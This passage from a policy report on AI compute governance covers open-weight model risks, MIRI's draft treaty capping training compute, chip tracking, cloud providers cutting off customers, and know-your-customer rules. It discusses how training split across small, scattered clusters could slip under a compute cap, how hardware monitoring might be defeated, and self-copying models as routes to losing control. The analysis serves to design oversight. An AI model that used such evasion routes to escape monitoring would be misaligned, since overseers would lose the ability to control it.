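Open models have helped defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

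### A decision nobody can reverse

If a company discovers that its closed model helps people build weapons, it can block those requests, ban users or withdraw the model. With an open model, it can only publish a warning and stop offering the download. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Barnett adds that even if every known holder agreed to delete a dangerous model, nobody could reliably verify that no copies remain.

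Releasing a model's weights can also undermine compute governance. A government that wants to prevent a 10^26-FLOP training run can look for clusters of tens of thousands of chips. To stop people from running a dangerous model the size of K3.1 Pro, it would have to look for clusters of about 18 chips. Rules that work through cloud companies wouldn't reach people who own their chips, a gap that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) identifies.

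Low running costs make both defence and attack more accessible. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was also less capable, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with it.

Developers often defend a release by comparing it with models that are already available. This is reasonable for a single release, but each new model then becomes the standard for judging the next. Moonshot's principle would allow open models to follow closed ones to any level of danger, as long as they stayed a few months behind.

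Many of the benefits of open weights don't require a model near the frontier. Cassava farmers don't need one that can attack the Linux kernel, and researchers can learn a great deal from last year's models. Holding back the weights of a model with a new dangerous capability would therefore preserve more of these benefits than a general ban on open weights, and would give defenders time to use the best closed models first. Researchers would still lose some chances to study the newest problems, and smaller companies would have to pay for closed models or wait.

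The compute barrier makes a policy of withholding model weights more practical, because only a few developers can train a model worth withholding. But the unilateralist's curse still applies, since a single developer that disagrees can release its weights to everyone. An effective rule would need support from at least the United States and China, where most of these developers are.

Neither the United States nor China has such a rule yet. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking capabilities of frontier models reportedly covers only closed ones. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting tools that find security flaws, according to AsiaOne. Applying those restrictions to general-purpose models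 that anyone can download could block releases like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

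## A proposed international cap on training compute

A rule against publishing dangerous weights takes effect only after someone has trained the model. A more ambitious approach would prevent the training by writing the compute barrier into international law and applying it to everyone, including the companies that can easily afford the compute today. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such a law, based partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

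The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has proposed a much more detailed version. Its researchers think that anyone who built superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work, with current methods would probably cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles for a ban that could last for decades. The ban would end only once researchers had a several-year record of solving the problem of control. In Gan's race model, it is a common speed rule with the speed set close to zero.

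The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without binding anyone else, they might have a couple of years before another developer caught up.

### The cap

| Training compute | Rule | Rent at November 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | Up to $22,000 |
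| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | $22,000 to $2.2 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Above $2.2 million |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Above $220,000 |

The cap is a hundredth of the American state threshold and less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they consider a cap that is too high much worse than one that is too low. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed cap. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

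For a run between the two limits, a developer would show all its code and data to a new international technical body and use only training methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause. It could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

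### Finding the chips

To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or with more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a smaller cluster could hardly break the cap alone.

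Each country would have to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities within 120 days. Big data centres could keep their present locations and owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is very hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Investigators could check sales records and interview technicians, but smugglers leave few records. Scher and colleagues estimate in the draft that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

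Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips. Inside the facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use, or require slow connections between chips, which allow models to run but make training impractical. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

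### Would a cap slow research?

A cap on training compute doesn't stop algorithms from improving. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in about four years at the threefold yearly gain discussed earlier, or about two and a half years at the sixfold gain. The cap could delay this if researchers needed a lot of compute to discover better algorithms.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements that contributed to Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the original papers. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, used eight chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat their experiments in about 28 hours, for less than $90. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no FLOP because they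 were more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic, although some took many chips to test.

Limiting research projects to GPT-2's training compute, or to the computing power of eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. The draft agreement's cap is about 500 times higher than the GPT-2 limit, and it applies to each training run rather than to a whole research project. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it in China either.

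The study counts only the experiments in published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts, much of the later testing at larger scale, and the secret work of closed labs. These could account for most of a lab's research compute, which would help explain why Anthropic's Jared Kaplan ranks compute so highly as a research input. The compute used to develop each improvement has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, so a strict cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. But scientists with less compute would learn to use it more carefully.

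Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Their draft covers research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

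Governments would enforce these limits by interviewing researchers, checking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few of them could pursue a new approach on ordinary computers without anyone noticing.

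### Training across scattered hardware

A developer might also try to link many clusters that are each too small to register. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how well this would work. Distant chips can't exchange results at every step, so they work alone for longer and send compressed updates over the internet. The model turns the resulting losses into two fractions:

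useful compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = useful compute × χ

The first fraction, η (eta), combines the losses from the sites' models drifting apart between updates, compression, and averaging results from sites that trained on different data. The second, χ (chi), is a penalty for training a model too small for its compute budget, because a small cluster lacks the memory for a larger model.

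In the cheapest arrangement that reaches 10^25 FLOP of useful compute, η is 0.37, so the chips would have to perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations. χ is about 0.63, so the model would be about as good as one trained on a single cluster with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The table lists the hardware price of a run at each legal limit.

| Rule | Limit | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | About 10^24 FLOP |
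| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | About 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The setup in the third row costs more than 120 times as much as the one in the second but provides only about three times the quality-adjusted compute. Scattered hardware can therefore exceed MIRI's cap slightly and cheaply, but approaching the frontier with it is very expensive. A slight breach might do little harm, because the cap is below the level that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous. That margin would shrink if algorithms kept improving.

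The larger figures are uncertain because Rahman had to extrapolate far beyond the biggest published run of this kind, which used less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model also assumes that the developer has up to two years and enough new training data.

Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, with the same 1,280-gigabyte limit as the current draft agreement. This would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25-FLOP model by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites need more staff, any of whom might report the operation. Rahman also recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice, but expects the registry and the rewards to work less well against a government than against a private group. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would burden everyone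 else.

### How governments could lose the option

Most governments don't want such a ban today, but they might later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, describes fifteen developments that could make a ban harder or impossible by then. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
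| Hardware | Developers learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Training across scattered sites improves; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, publishes it, or releases one that can run and copy itself |
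| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads beyond the United States and China, or the two go to war | |

The developments in the last column involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Registering clusters would also do little to contain a dangerous model that already existed. Of the three open models compared in the previous section, only Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to fit in an unregistered cluster's memory, and only slightly.

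These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Barnett therefore recommends steps that cost fairly little now. Governments could record where AI chips are, keep chip factories in a few countries, fund research on monitoring, and exchange information about data centres. A government that doubts MIRI's forecasts could still use most of these measures to enforce milder rules. Barnett also recommends that small customers rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. This would make chips easier to track but give cloud companies more control over who can use them.

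### Intrusion and limits on research

The proposed inspectors could see a company's trade secrets or the medical records in its training data. The draft lets them examine data only under supervision, requires a log of their access, and forbids them to remove storage devices. Military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues accept that some sensitive information might still leak. As precedents, they cite the two resident inspectors that American regulators keep at each commercial nuclear plant and the agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's missile sites.

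They also agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the alternative would eventually be more intrusive. If algorithms kept improving, home computers might one day be able to train a dangerous model, and governments would then have to watch everyone who owned a computer. This is a good argument for limiting research if the limits hold. If they fail, governments would have restricted science and might still have to choose between that surveillance and the risk of someone training a dangerous model at home.

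### Incentives to cheat

A country that kept training secretly could gain a large lead over those that stopped. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would have to monitor each other with their own intelligence services, and whistleblowers would be offered asylum. Any member could also request short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country. But each inspection would need the consent of the Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other country would have to find evidence some other way.

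Open defection could be fast because the chips would still exist. By the draft's arithmetic, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap in less than three hours and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. A country leaving legally would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but one that had decided to race would have no reason to wait.

The agreement would permit sanctions against such a country, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate for a justified strike, but that promise would be hard to rely on if the target were a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead, which might give the world a decade or more of warning, but decided this would sacrifice too many benefits. They expect strong verification and determined enforcement to be enough.

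Another argument for the cap is that nobody gains from winning a race to build a superintelligence that kills its makers. This persuades only governments that agree about the danger. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat, especially if everyone else had stopped.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that support can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. It describes a gradual route that would begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would test inspection methods before agreeing to any binding limit. Unlike voluntary pacing by companies, the final agreement would bind every developer in the member countries.

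### Power for the enforcers

The Executive Council could amend the agreement without other members' consent, and each country on it could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also decide which countries could buy chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying it reflects the power that the United States and China already have over AI, and they would let other countries join the council later.

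The cap's proposers concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because the first aligned superintelligence might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument addresses the coup scenario in which a small group has exclusive access to far better AI. It is weaker for the scenario in which a leader replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI, because under the cap governments could keep using the models they already had.

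The cap would also preserve some of today's inequality between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling models they had trained before the cap, while a newcomer would need an exemption to train an equally large one. Open-weight models would give newcomers an alternative, though a weaker one. But no company would have to raise billions of dollars for the next training run, which would remove much of the commercial pressure to race.

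## Infrastructure companies that cut off customers, from WikiLeaks to 2026

Under MIRI's draft agreement, governments could make a data centre's owner switch off its chips. A cloud company can already cut off a customer's access to chips, and it needs only a contract to do so. Most cloud contracts include acceptable-use terms, which list what customers may not do with the service. If those terms banned dangerous training runs, the company could enforce the ban against any developer that rents from it. Infrastructure companies have dropped websites far more often than they have stopped training runs, so the website cases are the best guide to how they might use this power.

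| Year | Provider and customer | Grounds | What set it off | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Amazon; WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents | Customers must hold the rights to their content and not endanger people | Publication of secret American diplomatic cables | Moved to a Swedish host within hours |
| 2017 | Cloudflare; the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site | Cloudflare may drop anyone at its sole discretion | The site's claim that Cloudflare secretly agreed with it | Went offline, then found smaller providers |
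| 2019 | Cloudflare; 8chan, a message board | Cloudflare's view that the board tolerated lawlessness | A mass shooting in El Paso, Texas | Returned under a new name after about three months |
| 2021 | Amazon; Parler, a social network popular with conservatives | The acceptable-use policy's ban on violent content | The attack on the US Capitol | Returned after five weeks with a small host |
| 2022 | Cloudflare; Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum | An immediate threat to life | Threats on the forum during a campaign against it | Found other providers and was still online in late 2025 |
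| 2025 | Microsoft; an Israeli military intelligence unit | A ban on mass surveillance of civilians | An investigation by the Guardian | Reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon |

### Amazon and WikiLeaks

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its servers with traffic, so it moved to Amazon Web Services, which was big enough to withstand them. Amazon stopped hosting the site within days. Senator Joe Lieberman, whose staff had contacted the company, claimed credit.

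Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision to cut off WikiLeaks. In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), the company said it doesn't screen customers in advance but expects them to follow its terms. It accused WikiLeaks of breaking two terms, which require customers to own or control the rights to their content and forbid content that injures anyone.

Both accusations were debatable. American law gives the government no copyright in its own documents, and WikiLeaks had so far published only a few hundred of the cables. WikiLeaks called Amazon cowardly and accused it of lying (*WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010), but found another host instead of suing.

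Amazon's terms were so broad that outsiders couldn't tell whether it had applied a rule or given in to a politician. Terms that banned "unsafe" AI could create the same doubt. A government that disliked a lab could pressure the lab's suppliers without going to court, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 also put pressure on companies that worked with Anthropic.

### Cloudflare's three exceptions

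Cloudflare's main business is protecting websites. It sits between a site and its visitors and filters out the fake traffic that attackers use to overwhelm servers. A hated site that loses this protection may not stay online for long. Attackers took the Daily Stormer offline as soon as Cloudflare dropped it, according to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*.

The Daily Stormer had already lost other suppliers that week, after a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where a man drove his car into a crowd and killed a woman. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service* reports that the web company GoDaddy gave the site 24 hours to find a new provider. Google then refused it too.

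In his announcement, *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the "tipping point" was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. He told staff in an email that he "woke up this morning in a bad mood", according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*. Fortune (2017) reports that he also called the decision arbitrary and admitted that he had too much power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that services like Cloudflare often have few competitors, and that companies would soon use the same tactic against people with more acceptable opinions.

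Two years later Prince dropped 8chan, where the El Paso gunman had apparently posted a manifesto. He gave a more general justification this time, appealing to the rule of law in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* and discussing Cloudflare's discomfort at judging content. 8chan quickly found another protection provider, but that provider rented its servers from Voxility, which cut the provider off. A customer can therefore lose service because of a decision by a company it has no contract with.

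At the end of August 2022, Cloudflare published a defence of keeping customers it found repugnant. The company wrote that after it dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments asked it much more often to drop human rights groups, and quoted its own reasoning back to it. Three days later its chief executive, Matthew Prince, dropped Kiwi Farms, whose users were threatening Clara Sorrenti, a streamer who had led a campaign against the site. He called this a "dangerous" decision for an infrastructure company to make (Fortune, 2022). According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he denied that the campaign had changed his mind and cited escalating threats over the previous 48 hours.

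The operator of Kiwi Farms complained that Cloudflare had sent only a vague notice and hadn't discussed the problem first (quoted in Initial Charge, 2022). In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare took X and ChatGPT offline for several hours. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) notes that Kiwi Farms stayed up because it no longer used Cloudflare.

### Parler's lawsuit

Amazon had warned Parler several times about violent posts before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Three days after the attack, it told Parler it would suspend the account the following night. Parler went offline and sued, alleging that Amazon had broken antitrust law, breached their contract and unlawfully interfered with Parler's business (*Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, Eric Goldman's blog).

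Parler asked the court to order its service restored before the trial. To get such an order, a company normally has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the request on 21 January.

Parler claimed that Amazon had violated antitrust law by acting to help Twitter, Parler's rival and a much larger Amazon customer. Rothstein found very little evidence that Amazon and Twitter had worked together. Parler also argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach, but another clause let Amazon suspend or end the service immediately. Parler didn't deny that users had broken the rules, but it did deny ignoring the problem. Rothstein also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured "obligating AWS to host the kind of abusive, violent content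 at issue", as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

According to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*, the judge didn't rule on Amazon's broader argument that a federal law protecting online services when they remove content could block some antitrust claims. The decision settled only Parler's emergency request. Parler later dropped the federal case and sued in state court.

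At the time of the ruling, Parler had only a bare web page that relied on a Russian-owned service, as Rosenblatt (2021) reports in *Parler loses early legal battle*. It returned properly on 15 February with SkySilk, a small American host. Parler argued that Amazon's decision had made other hosts wary of it, which may explain why its return took five weeks. An AI developer in Parler's position could expect a similar ruling if its contract allowed immediate suspension and it had plainly broken the terms. But if the developer's supplier also sold a rival AI model, the developer might have a stronger antitrust case than Parler did.

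### Microsoft and two disputed customers

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit's unofficial motto for the project was "a million calls an hour", according to CTech. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review, said its standard terms prohibited such surveillance, and hired an outside law firm.

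On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit. He stressed that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and could decide what to sell and to whom. The services included AI as well as storage, so a cloud company was enforcing its own rules on how a customer used AI. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel's defence ministry.

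Microsoft hadn't found the problem itself. An earlier review, announced in May, had found no evidence that Israel used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's article, investigators looked at contracts, accounts and internal messages, but not at the unit's data. They could see the unit's storage use in the Netherlands and its purchases of AI services, which supported parts of the story. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources knew things Microsoft couldn't check, partly because of its privacy promises to customers.

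Microsoft's cut-off came seven weeks after the article. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it also reported that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud next. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft.

Accounts differ on who made the decision in Microsoft's other dispute. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Smith replied that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His denial concerned the court as a customer.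 Techzine reports that he accepted that Khan's account was gone and said Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" the account.

According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the affair, but maintained that the court itself had decided who could use its accounts. Even if that is right, the court made its choice under American sanctions that threatened anyone who helped Khan. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Foreign governments may likewise look for alternatives to American suppliers of AI computing, since a safety rule enforced by American cloud companies would also give Washington a way to cut off foreign developers.

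### SpaceX's claim on Anthropic's compute

The nearest comparable case in frontier AI is a threat that nobody has carried out. In spring 2026 Anthropic was badly short of compute. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold rate. In May it rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's cluster of more than 220,000 GPUs in Memphis.

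Elon Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, wrote that he had met its senior staff and was impressed. In posts that Willison reproduces, he said SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) points out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the announcement of the deal didn't mention this right, and that it is unclear whether the contract does.

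Such a rule would be even vaguer than Amazon's in 2010. Musk didn't say who would decide what counts as harm, or how Anthropic could appeal. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic and scored far below it in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

Musk doesn't need the safety clause to end the agreements, because either company can do so on 90 days' notice for any reason. He said in May that SpaceX might want the chips back "if compute gets super tight", but promised a "reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The companies have since expanded the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the rent was due to reach about $3.1 billion a month by October, and that neither side could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

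In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could cancel its compute agreement with Anthropic when compute was scarce, then offer the compute back at two or three times the price. Musk answered that the cancellation clause worked both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Double the October rate would be $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. A supplier with that much power over a lab's budget could influence its safety decisions even if the two never discussed safety.

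The notice period is much too long to stop a dangerous training run. Even if the chips in Colossus 1 all ran only as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. A developer could finish six such runs between receiving notice and losing the cluster. To stop a run in time, a provider would need a right to suspend service immediately, like the one Amazon used against Parler.

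### Why a training cluster is harder to replace

A website can run on a few ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies rent out, but a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 linked H100s, which only a few suppliers can offer. A developer that lost its supplier could easily move its model. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything they need to resume training. For a model with a trillion parameters, the checkpoint might take up 16 terabytes, and the 17 trillion tokens of training text another 70. A ten-gigabit connection could transfer both in less than a day, but the developer might then wait months for enough chips.

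PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's clusters would cost Anthropic between $3 billion and $5 billion, or two to four months' rent at the time. Anthropic has other suppliers, so it would lose only part of its capacity. A smaller lab with a single supplier might have to stop training.

If the main cloud companies agreed to refuse an AI developer, they could delay it for much longer than Amazon delayed Parler. They would have less effect on someone who only wanted to use AI, because that person could run an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 chips from almost any small provider, much as Kiwi Farms found new companies to protect it.

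Cloud companies can't cut off developers that own their clusters. Google, Meta and SpaceX all train on their own chips, so cloud companies' terms would restrict Anthropic more than SpaceX. A chipmaker could restrict access more widely. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relayed a claim that Nvidia had told cloud companies to rent its GPUs only to customers Nvidia had approved. Control over the whole market would make restrictions harder to evade, but it would also leave a wrongly excluded developer with almost no other source of compute.

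Infrastructure companies do sometimes cut off customers by mistake. In 2026 the hosting company Railway accused Google Cloud of wrongly suspending its account without warning and causing a major outage (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*).

### What a provider can see

Thousands of people complained about posts on Parler and Kiwi Farms, which anyone could read, but a training run produces nothing for the public to complain about. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between those chips. From this it could estimate whether a run had passed a compute threshold, but it couldn't tell whether the developer had tested the model properly or was following its own safety policy.

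Providers can sometimes recognise forbidden training from the software a customer runs. In May 2022 Google banned making deepfakes on Colab, its service for using GPUs through a web browser. Users of one popular deepfake program then saw a warning that they might be running forbidden code. But frontier developers write much of their own training software, and its purpose is hard to infer because the same program can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Closer monitoring might reveal more, but it would also expose trade secrets to cloud companies that sell competing models.

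A cloud company that relied on publicity would probably act too late. Microsoft acted only after a newspaper investigation, and took seven weeks, by which time the customer had reportedly moved its data. A frontier training run might take 100 days, and the public might see no sign of trouble until the model is released. The lab's employees would usually know sooner, so a cloud company would need a way for them to report concerns. Laws that make providers identify their large customers would help with a different problem, developers that use false names.

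### What enforcement would cost the provider

Cloudflare lost very little money when it dropped the Daily Stormer, but SpaceX would lose a great deal by dropping Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a single customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose revenue and reduce the value of their own investments if they cut off the labs they have invested in.

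A provider can enforce its terms more strictly when compute is scarce, because it can easily replace a customer who would struggle to find chips elsewhere. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily rent Anthropic's chips to someone else because frontier compute was in such short supply. In a glut, the provider needs the customer more and may overlook a breach. The strength of private enforcement would therefore depend on the price of chips, which is unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

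A cloud company looks better suited to carrying out a regulator's decision than to making its own. Prince argued in 2017 that courts and legislators have a legitimacy in deciding what to forbid that companies lack. A regulator could judge whether a run broke a safety rule, using evidence that the lab wouldn't want a competitor to see, and then order the provider to suspend the run.

Suspending a training run also does less damage than taking down a website or a chatbot, because no users depend on the model yet and the developer can resume from the last checkpoint. At November 2026 prices, 29,000 idle H100s would cost about $2.2 million a day. Suspending the run for a week while an independent panel heard the lab's appeal would cost about $15 million, or 7% of the run's total cost.

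## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

A regulator can order a cloud company to suspend a dangerous training run only if it knows the run exists and who is behind it. Governments deal with a similar problem in banking through know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and keep records about them. Several researchers want similar rules for compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power.

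### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles a compute provider could play: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, a cloud provider protects its customers' models from theft. It controls the buildings, the network and the software built into the hardware, so it can do much of this work without opening a customer's files. But it can't make a lab train its staff well or limit which employees can copy a model. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a government's best hackers.

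A cloud provider acting as a record keeper logs who used which machines and when. Providers already do this to bill customers and fix faults. Regulators could use the records to see who is training large models, or to trace a model to its developer after an accident, but the records wouldn't show what the model could do.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks what its customers claim. It can confirm a company's identity, estimate how much compute the company used, and often tell whether the company was training a model or running a finished one. It can't confirm that the company ran a particular safety test or excluded dangerous biological data from its training set.

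A cloud provider acting as an enforcer could close accounts, or refuse a large cluster to any developer that hadn't notified the government of its training run. But it can't block a particular model, because it would have to read the customer's code or data to recognise that model.

| What the provider may hold | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
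| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the chips are probably training a model | Yes, but usually at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | A closer estimate of the compute used | Yes, but usually at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data, the model itself | What the customer is building and how it tested it | The provider doesn't normally see these |

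A large training run leaves a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, but send little to the internet. In experiments cited by Heim and colleagues, a program distinguished ten kinds of AI model from such signals with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

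Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are frontier training runs, and the program misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six flags would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, and investigating when the declaration and the signals don't match.

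Confidential computing might eventually let a provider check more. Some chips, including the H100, have a sealed area that keeps code and data secret but can issue a proof about them. A lab could use it to prove, without showing anyone the model, that it had run a safety test. Nobody had fully tested these methods on commercial workloads when Heim and colleagues wrote. The proof also wouldn't show that the test was a good one.

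### From chip-hours to training compute

Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so a bill sets an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done:

maximum compute = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second

In the opening example, 70 million chip-hours at the chips' 16-bit peak give a limit of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is two and a half times the compute the run used, and the gap would be wider if the customer used some of the chips for other work.

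The limit is most useful for identifying customers who can't have reached 10^26 FLOP. At an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, reaching that total takes at least 28 million H100-hours, which would cost about $87 million at November 2026 prices. But an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training. To be safe, a provider would have to assume the faster speed and look more closely at any customer who uses more than 14 million H100-hours.

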